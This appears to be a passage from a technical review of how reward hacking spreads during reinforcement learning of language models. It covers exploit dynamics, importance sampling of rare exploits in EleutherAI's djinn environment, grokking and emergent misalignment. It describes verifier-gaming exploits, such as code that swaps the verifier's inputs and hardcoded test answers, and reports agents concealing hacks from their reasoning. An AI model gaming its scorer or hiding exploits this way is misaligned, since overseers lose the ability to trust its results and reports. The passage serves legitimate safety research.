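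A better exploit can replace the dominant one only if the model still produces it. In run 1, the judge accepted the bare claim of correctness 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the exploit that had spread. But the claim had disappeared from the model's outputs, and the other exploit remained dominant. An exploit that is rare at the start but works very reliably can therefore matter later in training, if the model keeps producing it.

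### Why honest answers can lose despite earning more rewards

Exposure predicts which exploit will spread first, but it would predict wrongly if honest answers were included. In the runs with two seeded patterns, the judges accepted 21–22% of the starting model's answers, or about 55 per step. Fewer than six of these used the seeded patterns, and most of the other 50 or so were presumably honest solutions. Honest solutions therefore began with at least ten times as many rewards as the leading exploit, but the exploit still took over.

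Failed attempts explain part of this. At the start, honest attempts make up nearly all of the answers, so the judge's acceptance rate for them is close to the group average and their expected advantage is close to zero. The rewards for successful attempts roughly balance the penalties for failed ones. An exploit that works 61% of the time has a large positive expected advantage, so using it more often raises the score. A model that already tries to solve the problem almost every time can raise its score through honest attempts only by getting better at solving problems.

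Another explanation is that rewards for an exploit reinforce one another more than rewards for honest work do. An exploit such as "{" is the same string on every problem, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all of them. Rewarding a correct algebra solution may do little to help the model solve a geometry problem. This is an interpretation, since Lyu and colleagues did not measure how much either kind of reward affects performance on other problems.

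A theoretical result in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows what the explanation requires. Let p<sub>H</sub> and p<sub>G</sub> be the probabilities of a rewarded exploit and a correct answer. Let s<sub>H</sub> and s<sub>G</sub> be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each of them more likely as quickly as possible. If the two directions are unrelated, the paper's equations imply that the exploit gains on honest answers when

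p<sub>H</sub> |s<sub>H</sub>|² > p<sub>G</sub> |s<sub>G</sub>|²

|s<sub>G</sub>| is small if correct answers to different problems pull the parameters in different directions, because the pulls partly cancel when averaged. Suppose correct answers are 15 times as common as the exploit and fall into m equally common kinds. Suppose also that the kinds pull in unrelated directions, and that each kind alone would pull as strongly as the exploit. Then |s<sub>G</sub>|² is |s<sub>H</sub>|²/m, and the exploit gains if m is more than 15. Mathematics problems could easily be that varied, but nobody appears to have measured m. The equations also assume exact gradients and leave out GRPO's normalisation.

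For a model with one prompt and three separate outcomes (correct, exploit and rejected), the same theory predicts that the more common accepted outcome would gain probability over the other. By that prediction, honest answers would have won easily in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. They lost, which suggests that how learning carries over between problems matters, as well as the number of rewards.

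Some indirect evidence supports this. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to estimate which programming problems did most to spread hacking to other problems. The model's answers to the top three were all shortcuts, including a program that returned its input unchanged in every case but one. The simulator also estimates how correct answers affect other problems, so comparing the two sets of estimates would be a more direct test. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes a related effect in agents trained over several turns, whose reasoning can become nearly identical for different inputs. It shows that uniform text can spread during reinforcement learning, but not that uniformity makes exploits spread.

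An exploit may be a procedure that gives different outputs for different prompts, rather than a single string. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports an experiment in which Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the scorer checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint was a gaming policy of this kind. Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the scorer accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint was also easier than applying the rules.

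An experimenter could separate these explanations by planting two exploits with equal propensity and acceptance. One would be a fixed word, and the other would be a word that varied with the type of problem and had to be learned separately for each type. If the fixed word needed far fewer rewards to spread, that would support the idea that rewards for a uniform behaviour reinforce one another. Repeating the test with more types of problem would show how quickly this benefit grows with the number of types.

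### What formal results add

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) studies algorithms that learn about a language model by sampling from it, and proves a lower bound on the time they need to find a good policy. The bound depends on *coverage*, which is roughly how much probability the starting model gives to good answers. Without good coverage, an algorithm can still learn from few reward labels, but it may need a great deal of computation. Under further assumptions, it is enough for each token of a good answer to be reasonably likely, even if the whole answer is rare.

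The bound applies to both honest and gaming policies, since "good" here just means highly rewarded. However, it only limits how fast the best algorithm could be. It doesn't predict how many steps GRPO will take, and GRPO could still take longer to learn a policy with a lower minimum.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that the reward rises slowly in training when it varies little between a model's answers. In some of its experiments, training on a less accurate reward improved the true score more than training on the true reward did within the same training budget. This matters when comparing a flawed environment with a patched one. If honest successes are very rare, patching the flaw removes most of the variation in reward along with the exploit, and this loss of variation may slow honest learning.

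The variation in reward doesn't show which policy will benefit from it. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of q(1 − q), which is 0.16 on the hard problems and 0.23 on the easy ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that when k answers in a group of G pass, the update scales with √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half pass. Both measures are higher for the easy problems, where no exploit took hold. None of these results gives the number of rewards an exploit needs between its first success and its onset, so the only estimates come from training runs.

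## Estimating how likely an exploit is while it is still rare

An experimenter needs an exploit's propensity to calculate its exposure, but propensity is hard to measure when the exploit is rare. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers has only a 0.4% chance of appearing in 4,000 samples, the number Lyu and colleagues used for each set of problems. But the 19.3 million answers Deng and colleagues generated across their training runs would contain about 19 examples, and a flawed scorer could reward any of them.

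A rare behaviour can look absent in a small sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled.

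### What zero hits can rule out

If an exploit's true rate is π, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − π)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives as the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The limit is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

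If an exploit never appears in 4,000 samples, the upper limit on its rate is about one in 1,300. At that rate, training with 256 answers per step could still reward the exploit about once every five steps, or nearly 60 times in a 300-step run. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million samples in which the exploit never appears.

The limit applies only to exploits that the detector recognises, and only to the checkpoint and mix of problems sampled. It is also a limit on the average rate, and an exploit can be much more common on some problems than on others. An exploit with an average rate of one in 10,000 might occur in 10% of answers to one problem in a thousand and nowhere else. A group of 16 answers to such a problem would then contain the exploit at least once about 81% of the time.

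Estimating how often an exploit occurs takes more samples than finding it once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) suggests about a million ordinary samples for a probability of one in 100,000. The exploit would then appear about ten times, giving an estimate with a typical random error of about a third.

### How importance sampling works

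Importance sampling makes the exploit more common, then corrects for having done so. It has four steps:

1. Choose a *proposal*, another way of generating answers that produces the exploit much more often.
2. Sample n answers from the proposal and check each for the exploit.
3. Give each exploit a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.
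4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ E<sub>i</sub> × p(y<sub>i</sub>)/q(y<sub>i</sub>)

Here E<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer y<sub>i</sub> contains the exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the proposal. If the proposal generates only the opening words and the original model generates the rest, the probabilities of the rest cancel, so the weight depends only on the opening.

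In this invented example, a model begins its reasoning with "How do the tests check this?" once in 100,000 answers, and 20% of those answers use an exploit, so this route produces two exploits per million answers. The experimenter instead samples from a proposal distribution that produces this opening half the time. Of 1,000 samples, about 500 have the opening and 100 contain the exploit. Each exploit's weight is the opening's probability under the model divided by its probability under the proposal, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of two in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 answers to find one exploit by this route.

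Now suppose the model also has a more common route to the same exploit. One in 1,000 of its answers begins with "A simple solution should pass", and 2% of those answers use the exploit. This adds 20 exploits per million, for a true total of 22. But only one in 100,000 samples from the proposal begins this way. A run of 1,000 samples will almost always miss the second route and give an estimate of about two in a million, which is 11 times too low. About once in 5,000 runs, the sample will include an exploit by this route. Its weight is 100, so it alone raises the estimate to about one in ten. The importance sampling estimate is still unbiased, because its average over all possible runs is exactly 22 in a million, but nearly every run gives an underestimate.

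Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem *under-coverage* in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the proposal has missed an important route, because the answers with the largest weights are missing from the sample. Long openings make the problem worse, since an opening's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each of 50 tokens 80% of the probability that the proposal does, the weight is about 0.00001.

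Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly e<sup>D</sup>. For a rare exploit, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the model's own distribution of answers that contain the exploit. With far fewer samples, the estimate will very probably fall short of the true rate. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the corresponding bounds for rare events.

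Finding a good proposal distribution can be as hard as finding the exploit. Wu and Hilton (2024) make this point in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* about searching for inputs that trigger a rare output. If the search finds no such inputs, the estimated probability is zero.

Better proposals help. Angell and colleagues added a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and sometimes switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang and colleagues trained a modified copy of the model as the proposal. They tested it on events as rare as one in a billion, but only with models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and events whose true rates they could check independently. Liu and colleagues avoid a separate proposal by repeatedly copying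 the partial answers that seem most likely to lead to the event and adjusting their weights. Exploits in a training environment are a harder case because the experimenter may not know all the ways the model could reach them.

### Exploits that reinforcement learning barely taught

The research group EleutherAI built djinn, an environment with 26 types of exploit. It turned to estimating how likely rare exploits are after reinforcement learning in djinn produced little hacking. Each type of exploit has its own flawed verifier, and a secure verifier provides the gold score. The easiest exploits only require a particular string in a code comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints about the flaws, disguised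 as specifications, logs or error messages.

EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. The gap overstates the hacking, because many of the answers behind it were honest programs with bugs that the flawed verifier missed.

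The group then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited under 5%. So a model's ability to find exploits on request doesn't reliably predict how often it will use them unasked. The result fits EleutherAI's explanation for Qwen's slow learning but isn't a test of it, because the comparison didn't include reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

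### Borrowing a donor model's reasoning

In a later study, EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for signs that a model was starting to learn an exploit. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of djinn exploits, saved checkpoints, and tested them on other types of exploit. It chose supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning partly because this allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve.

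To get suitable openings, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the *donor*, on the test problems paired with exploits but no reasoning. When they let the donor reason before answering, it often reasoned about how to exploit the verifier. The researchers put the first few words of this reasoning at the start of the studied model's reasoning and let that model finish. The weight was the opening's probability under the studied model divided by its probability under the donor.

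The studied model should assign the donor's openings a relatively high probability because the fine-tuning didn't train the donor's reasoning directly. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts and had an average log-probability of −15.8, which corresponds to a probability of about one in seven million. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits almost as often, in 3.8% of attempts, but were typically trillions of times less likely. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits in only 0.5% of attempts.

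The researchers compared the estimates with exploit rates from ordinary sampling. They sampled 64 answers per problem at the first five checkpoints and three per problem at the rest.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate in ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
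| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

EleutherAI describes the estimates up to checkpoint 15 as two to five orders of magnitude too low. They are also very noisy, falling by a factor of 1,000 between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate was rising. Each early estimate typically depended on only one to ten successful exploits. Some later estimates exceed 100%, which is possible because the formula does not limit the sum of the weights. By the time the estimates were roughly right, ordinary sampling was already finding many exploits.

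For four of the more complicated types, ordinary sampling found no exploits until checkpoint 25, where importance sampling estimated a rate of 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. Each earlier checkpoint apparently had about 4,000 ordinary answers to these problems, so the rule of three limits the rate to about 0.076%. The importance-sampling estimates at those checkpoints ranged from under two in a trillion to 0.0074%. These are all below the limit, so there were too few ordinary samples to tell which estimates, if any, were accurate.

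An estimate that is too low can still be useful if it rises before the exploit becomes common. For each exploit type, EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate rose over the first two or three checkpoints, and used this slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. Six of the 16 cases passed 10%. With the longer of two observation periods, all six had steeper slopes than the other ten. With the shorter period, a case that passed 10% had a steeper slope than one that didn't in 90% of pairs. Openings from the unrelated Qwen donor predicted less well, and Claude's openings did no better than chance.

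EleutherAI warns that this prediction task was too easy. Eight of the ten cases that stayed below 10% came from models trained on other material, so the slopes mostly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The other two came from the exploit-trained model. A random ranking of that model's eight exploit types would put those two last one time in 28, so the result is encouraging but weak. A monitor for real reinforcement learning would have to distinguish exploits within one run, including types nobody had anticipated.

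### Accidental and deliberate exploits

To understand the low estimates, the researchers searched the reasoning behind successful exploits in ordinary samples for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% of the way through |
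| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% of the way through |

Most early exploits followed reasoning that seemed unrelated to exploiting the verifier. The donor's openings began with exploit-related reasoning, so they missed the model's most common route, as in the invented example. Even the exploits whose reasoning contained exploit-related words were far more common than estimated. At checkpoint 15, they made up 37.5% of exploits, or about 0.17% of all answers, which is more than 30,000 times the estimate. In these answers, the model usually turned to the exploit late in its reasoning, so an opening that mentioned it immediately would miss this route too.

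EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking "accidental" and the later ones as "deliberate". If the same happens in reinforcement learning, a model could earn its first rewards for gaming before it reasons about the scorer. Those rewards could make the exploit common, and explicit reasoning might come later. Beigi and colleagues, by contrast, found visible hacking only when direct questions also revealed signs of an evaluator model.

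The word search is weak evidence about intent. The models that Wang and colleagues trained could hide an exploit behind ordinary-looking reasoning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports coding agents that submitted a hack but omitted it from their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. An exploit without suspicious words may therefore still be deliberate, though some may be misunderstandings. One of the two exploits at checkpoint 1 required a particular string in the code, and a model could include that string because the hint looked like an ordinary specification.

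The mix of exploit types also changed during training. A few types accounted for most early exploits, and the types that appeared later were generally more complicated. This could partly explain the rise in explicit reasoning, since complicated exploits may require more planning. Comparing the reasoning within each type would help test this. The types might also appear in a different order in reinforcement learning, where the model has to find the exploits itself.

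Two rates are therefore worth recording when measuring how hard a gaming policy is to find. The first is the rate of exploits by any route, which determines how soon training first rewards an exploit. The second is the rate of exploits that follow reasoning about the scorer, which may be much lower and is closer to the propensity of a policy with an evaluator model. Openings that mention the exploit can help estimate the second rate, but they can't show that the first is low enough for a training run to be safe.

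## Why the policy learned first may not be the cheaper one

A policy that reaches onset early was quick to learn in one training run. That doesn't mean the network needs fewer parameters to store it or will still follow it after more training. Learning speed depends on how often the model produced the behaviour before the run, luck in sampling, how often and how strongly the scorer rewards the behaviour, how much success on one prompt helps on others, and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes). A change in any of these can reverse the order in which a network learns two policies.

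### What can reverse the order

Lyu and colleagues reversed the order of learning by changing the model's head start. Three of their seeded runs used the same judge but different random seeds and different doses of exploit data, and the exploit that the judge accepted most often spread first in only one. A larger head start also seemed to make an exploit more likely to spread at all. In the runs with the four main judges, 7 of 112 exploits reached onset when they made up 4% of the fine-tuning data, 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and none at 0.3%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance. A head start comes from the data a model has already seen, so another model with the same architecture might not have it.

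Luck can change which policy is learned first, even between runs with the same setup. Suppose one exploit takes 50 steps on average to earn its first reward and another takes 100. If both earn rewards at constant rates, the slower one earns a reward first with probability (1/100) / (1/50 + 1/100), or one time in three. That early reward then makes the slower exploit more common, which can keep it ahead.

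A behaviour that is rewarded more often can spread before one that the model initially produces more often. In one of the seeded pairs, a bare claim of correctness spread before a more common fake system notice because the judge accepted the claim three times as often. The size of the reward relative to the model's average reward also matters. Under the formula from Shang and colleagues, an output's logit changes at the rate π(r − V), where π is the output's probability, r is its reward and V is the average reward. If one behaviour makes up 10% of outputs and earns 0.5, and another makes up 4% and earns 1, the first grows slightly faster when V is 0.1 (0.040 against 0.036). When easier problems raise V to 0.3, the second grows faster (0.028 against 0.020).

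Transfer between prompts may explain why hardcoding overtook the more common wrong programs in the runs by Deng and colleagues. A wrong program that passes one problem's visible examples rarely works on the next, whereas hardcoding works the same way on every problem. Nobody varied transfer while keeping everything else the same, so the runs don't isolate its effect.

The choice of optimiser can determine which of two features a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD, the basic form of gradient descent, with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The networks could predict the label from a core feature, which they were supposed to learn, or from a spurious feature that merely correlated with the label. When the two optimisers had reached about the same training loss, the experimenters measured how strongly each feature could be decoded from the network,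 averaging over five seeds. The correlations for the core and spurious features were 0.23 and 0.74 with SGD, and 0.70 and 0.51 with Adam. Networks trained with either optimiser picked up the spurious feature early, but those trained with Adam soon replaced it with the core feature.

However, Adam-like optimisers don't always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel that gave a clue to the label. Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly, was better than SGD at learning the digit when the pixel was bright, but worse when it was faint.

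### Predictive features and available features

Research on shortcut learning distinguishes two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately, using artificial data with a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right less often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

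Some use of the shortcut is sensible because it carries information, so the researchers compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier and counted only the extra reliance. When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it even though it was less accurate. This bias grew with network depth and was much weaker in linear models than in networks with a nonlinear hidden layer.

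Their theory predicts how much extra amplification makes up for lower predictivity. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. The feature's predictivity is ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)), where erf is the error function. A two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less accurate feature if that feature's amplification is at least 1.24 times as large. The result holds only for very wide networks and relies on several approximations, so we should not expect the 1.24 figure to hold in practice.

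The same effect appears with photographs. When Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise types of bird, it relied on the background more than the background's accuracy as a predictor justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour did not change how informative the birds were, but it made the classifier better at recognising birds in front of misleading scenery.

For a model trained on a flawed score, acceptance rate corresponds to predictivity, because it measures how reliably a behaviour earns reward. Availability corresponds to the head start and to how easily one success spreads to other prompts. A model can therefore learn an exploit before honest work because the scorer accepts the exploit more reliably, because the exploit is more available, or both. A step count doesn't distinguish these causes.

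Even in image classification, experimenters can't always measure a shortcut's availability separately from how well it predicts the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut correlated with the label and found that its measured availability rose with the correlation. When a dataset held several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later than another. An experimenter who ranks exploits before training should expect the same problem.

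### Grokking: what a network learns first and what it keeps

In the examples so far, outside conditions changed which solution came first. Grokking shows that a network can learn one solution and later replace it with one that needs a smaller parameter norm, even when the data and training settings stay the same. Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2021. In the standard example, a small transformer learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon answers all of those correctly, but it fails on the rest. Much later in training, it starts answering the unseen pairs correctly as well.

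Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general solution is more efficient than memorising, even though the network learns to memorise first. They use *circuit* for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the scores the network gives to each possible answer. One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces equally large logits, and so equal confidence in the right answer, with a smaller parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters).

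Efficiency matters because of the loss that the network minimises:

L = L<sub>CE</sub> + (α/2)‖θ‖²

L<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers. The second term is *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared parameter norm ‖θ‖², and α sets its strength. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the cross-entropy by making its logits larger, but this usually takes larger parameters, which increase the penalty. A more efficient circuit produces larger logits with the same parameter norm, so gradient descent can reduce the loss further by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other, even when training accuracy is perfect.

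Varma and colleagues built a toy model in which they could set speed and efficiency independently. It has two fixed tables of answers, one that memorises and one that generalises, each with an adjustable strength that is the product of two numbers. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other, so a table's strength grows slowly if one of its numbers starts very small. When the generalising table was efficient but slow, the model memorised first and generalised later. When the generalising table was both slow and inefficient, its strength never grew. When it was efficient and as fast as the memorising table, the model generalised without a delay.

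They then asked when a general circuit should be more efficient than a memorising one. A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, so it needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits as the dataset grows. A general circuit already gets new examples right and needs no extra norm. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few examples and less efficient with many, with a *critical dataset size* in between at which the two are equal. This size depends on the circuits' relative efficiency, so it shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

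The first test measured efficiency directly. Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels to get ones that could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get ones that almost only generalised, and checked that over 95% of logit size came from the trigonometric method networks are known to use for this task. They then grouped the networks by logit size and compared norms within each group. As predicted, the norm rose with dataset size for memorising networks and stayed flat for generalising ones. Networks trained from different random seeds varied considerably, probably because one algorithm can have many versions with different efficiencies.

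The critical size also implies that a network that generalises should stop doing so if it is trained further on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero, even though nothing in the subset was new to the network or contradicted what it had learned. The drop came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay. They called this *ungrokking* and found it on several other tasks. This is the most persuasive of their tests, because few other explanations would predict both the sharp drop and its independence from weight decay.

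Their last, less definite prediction was that near the critical size, a network might settle on one circuit or on a mixture of the two, and that a mixture would give middling test accuracy. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended up with a mixture, one with 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully, so the six might have done the same with more training.

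### Later work on the efficiency explanation

Networks can also grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues acknowledged as the main limit of their explanation. They suggested that gradient descent itself might have an effect similar to that of weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) presents a stronger objection, because in its modular arithmetic experiments networks generalised late without weight decay while their parameter norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar results by Kumar and colleagues on modular addition and by Golechha on images of digits.

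These results refute the idea that the norm has to fall before a network can generalise. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, which compares the circuits' norms at equal logits. Without weight decay nothing limits the logits, so the network's norm can rise while it switches to the circuit that needs less norm to produce logits of a given size. A direct test would be to train networks without weight decay and measure the norm of both circuits at the same logit size.

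Other work tests whether the norm controls when a network groks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width but different design generalised at similar norms, which looks like a threshold. The activation function mainly affected how quickly they reached those norms. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested for a threshold by controlling the norm directly. They first found the norm at which small networks generalised in normal training, then rescaled the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of that value.

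The networks generalised at whatever norm they were held at, but the delay grew roughly as e<sup>7.5ρ</sup>, so holding the norm 10% higher about doubled it. With a fixed training budget, a network held at a high norm would seem unable to generalise when it only needed more time, just like a run that stops before onset. Rescaling the parameters once without holding the norm afterwards had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. The relationship between norm and delay also flattened at high norms.

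Theories that don't rely on the norm also distinguish which solution training ends with from when it gets there. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) ranks solutions by the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more directions in parameter space leave the loss almost unchanged. In the small quadratic networks it studies, the general solution has the lower coefficient. But the coefficient doesn't predict when the network switches to that solution, because the timing depends on the optimiser's path.

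The learning rule can prevent the switch. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with ordinary backpropagation grokked on modular addition. Networks trained with sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learned the training set but still had near-zero test accuracy after 15,000 passes through it. The same happened with feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random numbers. The paper finds that the failed networks kept more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes this weight, so the result fits Varma and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the only cause.

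The size of the network can decide whether memorising comes first at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two learning times separately, much as an experimenter would measure honest and gaming policies with only one of them rewarded. For generalisation, they counted the epochs (passes through the training data) that a small transformer needed to learn modular division. For memorisation, they counted the epochs it needed to learn an equally large set of random labels. They fitted the memorisation time as

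T<sub>mem</sub> ≈ 12.1 × e<sup>11.1f</sup>

Here f is the information in the labels divided by the network's capacity, which they estimated at 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the training labels hold about 43,300 bits. By this formula, a network with 200,000 parameters memorises them in about 260 epochs and one with a million parameters in about 22. Generalisation time fell less steeply than memorisation time as networks grew. Small networks therefore generalised before memorising, while large ones trained on the same data memorised first.

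The size at which the two times crossed predicted fairly well the size at which networks began to grok, though with a consistent offset. This suggests that separate training runs may help predict a joint one. However, Song and Ye left out runs that never reached the accuracy threshold, which makes both times look shorter than they are. Some memorising probably also happened during the generalisation runs.

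### What grokking implies for honest and gaming policies

The analogy between gaming and the memorising solution, and between honesty and the general one, can fail. Memorising is inefficient because the network has to store every example. A fixed trick like the lone "{" requires storing almost nothing and works on every prompt, so it could be both faster to learn and more efficient than solving the problems. A gaming policy that hardcodes a separate answer for each test is closer to memorising and should become less efficient as the number of problems grows.

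A late switch driven by weight decay, as in grokking, is also unlikely in a typical reinforcement learning run. In the common optimiser AdamW, weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Truong and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 1, which would halve the parameters in about 700 steps if gradient updates did not offset the decay. Lyu and colleagues trained for 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Even with a coefficient of 0.1, weight decay would shrink the parameters by only 0.003% over that whole run. Differences in reward can still replace one exploit with another in that time.

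### Narrow and general misalignment

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied emergent misalignment in language models of realistic size. This occurs when a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one field, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared this general solution with a narrow one, giving bad advice only about medicine, which would also fit the training data. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour in other fields. Without the penalty, the models learned the general solution.

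They then compared the solutions by loss at equal parameter norm. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and an experimenter can scale this change up or down before measuring the loss on the training data. If, to use invented numbers, the general solution reaches a loss of 1.0 with a change of norm 2 and the narrow solution needs a change of norm 5 to reach the same loss, the general solution is more efficient, in much the same sense as a general circuit in grokking. They also measured stability by adding random noise to the learned change and recording how quickly the loss rose. The general solution did better on both measures, so here the solution that models learned by default was also the more efficient one.

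Neither measure removes the head start that pretraining gives the general solution. The norm counts only the change from the pretrained model, which may already represent a generally harmful character that a small change can bring out. In a network without that history, the narrow solution might require a smaller change than the general one. The extra penalty may also have led training to an inefficient version of the narrow solution, so the measured norm is an upper limit on the norm such a solution needs.

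The norm can be ambiguous. Many fine-tuning methods store the change as a product of two small matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other changes their combined norm but not the model's behaviour, so it is safer to measure the norm of the product. Truong and colleagues found that normalisation layers, which nearly all language models have, weaken the link between parameter size and outputs. Two changes of equal norm in different layers can have very different effects. A solution that is stable under random noise could still disappear after a few more updates, because random noise rarely points in the direction that further training would take.

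### Making the comparison fairer

To compare the policies themselves, an experimenter can start by matching their propensities. Lyu and colleagues' seeding method can make an exploit more common, and choosing harder problems can make honest success rarer. If both policies then succeed in 1% of answers and the scorer accepts every success, they also earn rewards at the same rate. But seeding also gives the model practice at the exploit, and choosing harder problems changes the honest task.

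Randomly withholding rewards is a less reliable way to equalise reward frequency. Suppose only one policy receives rewards, and let p be its share of answers and a the probability that one of those answers is rewarded. Its expected score relative to the group average is a − pa, so its net reinforcement per answer is proportional to pa(1 − p). An exploit that makes up 1% of answers and always succeeds gets 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the model solves 30% of the problems and the scorer rewards one correct solution in 30, honest work receives equally many rewards but gets only 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, because the scorer treats the other 29 correct solutions as failures.

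Repeating the comparison from several initialisations shows whether the result depends on one model's history. New random seeds are enough to test for luck in sampling, but testing for a head start from pretraining requires models with different pretraining data. Starting from random parameters removes the head start, but this works only for tasks as small as modular arithmetic.

To compare norms, the experimenter picks a level of performance that both policies can reach, such as earning reward on 90% of new prompts, and looks for the smallest parameter change that achieves it. Because the solutions Varma and colleagues found varied so much between seeds, one run per policy is not enough. It is better to train each policy several times, with increasing penalties on the size of the change, and keep the smallest change that still reaches 90%. The same fine-tuned models can be reused for the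 noise test, with the noise set to a fixed fraction of the size of each change, such as 10% and 30%. Description length, which is measured in bits, provides a separate check.

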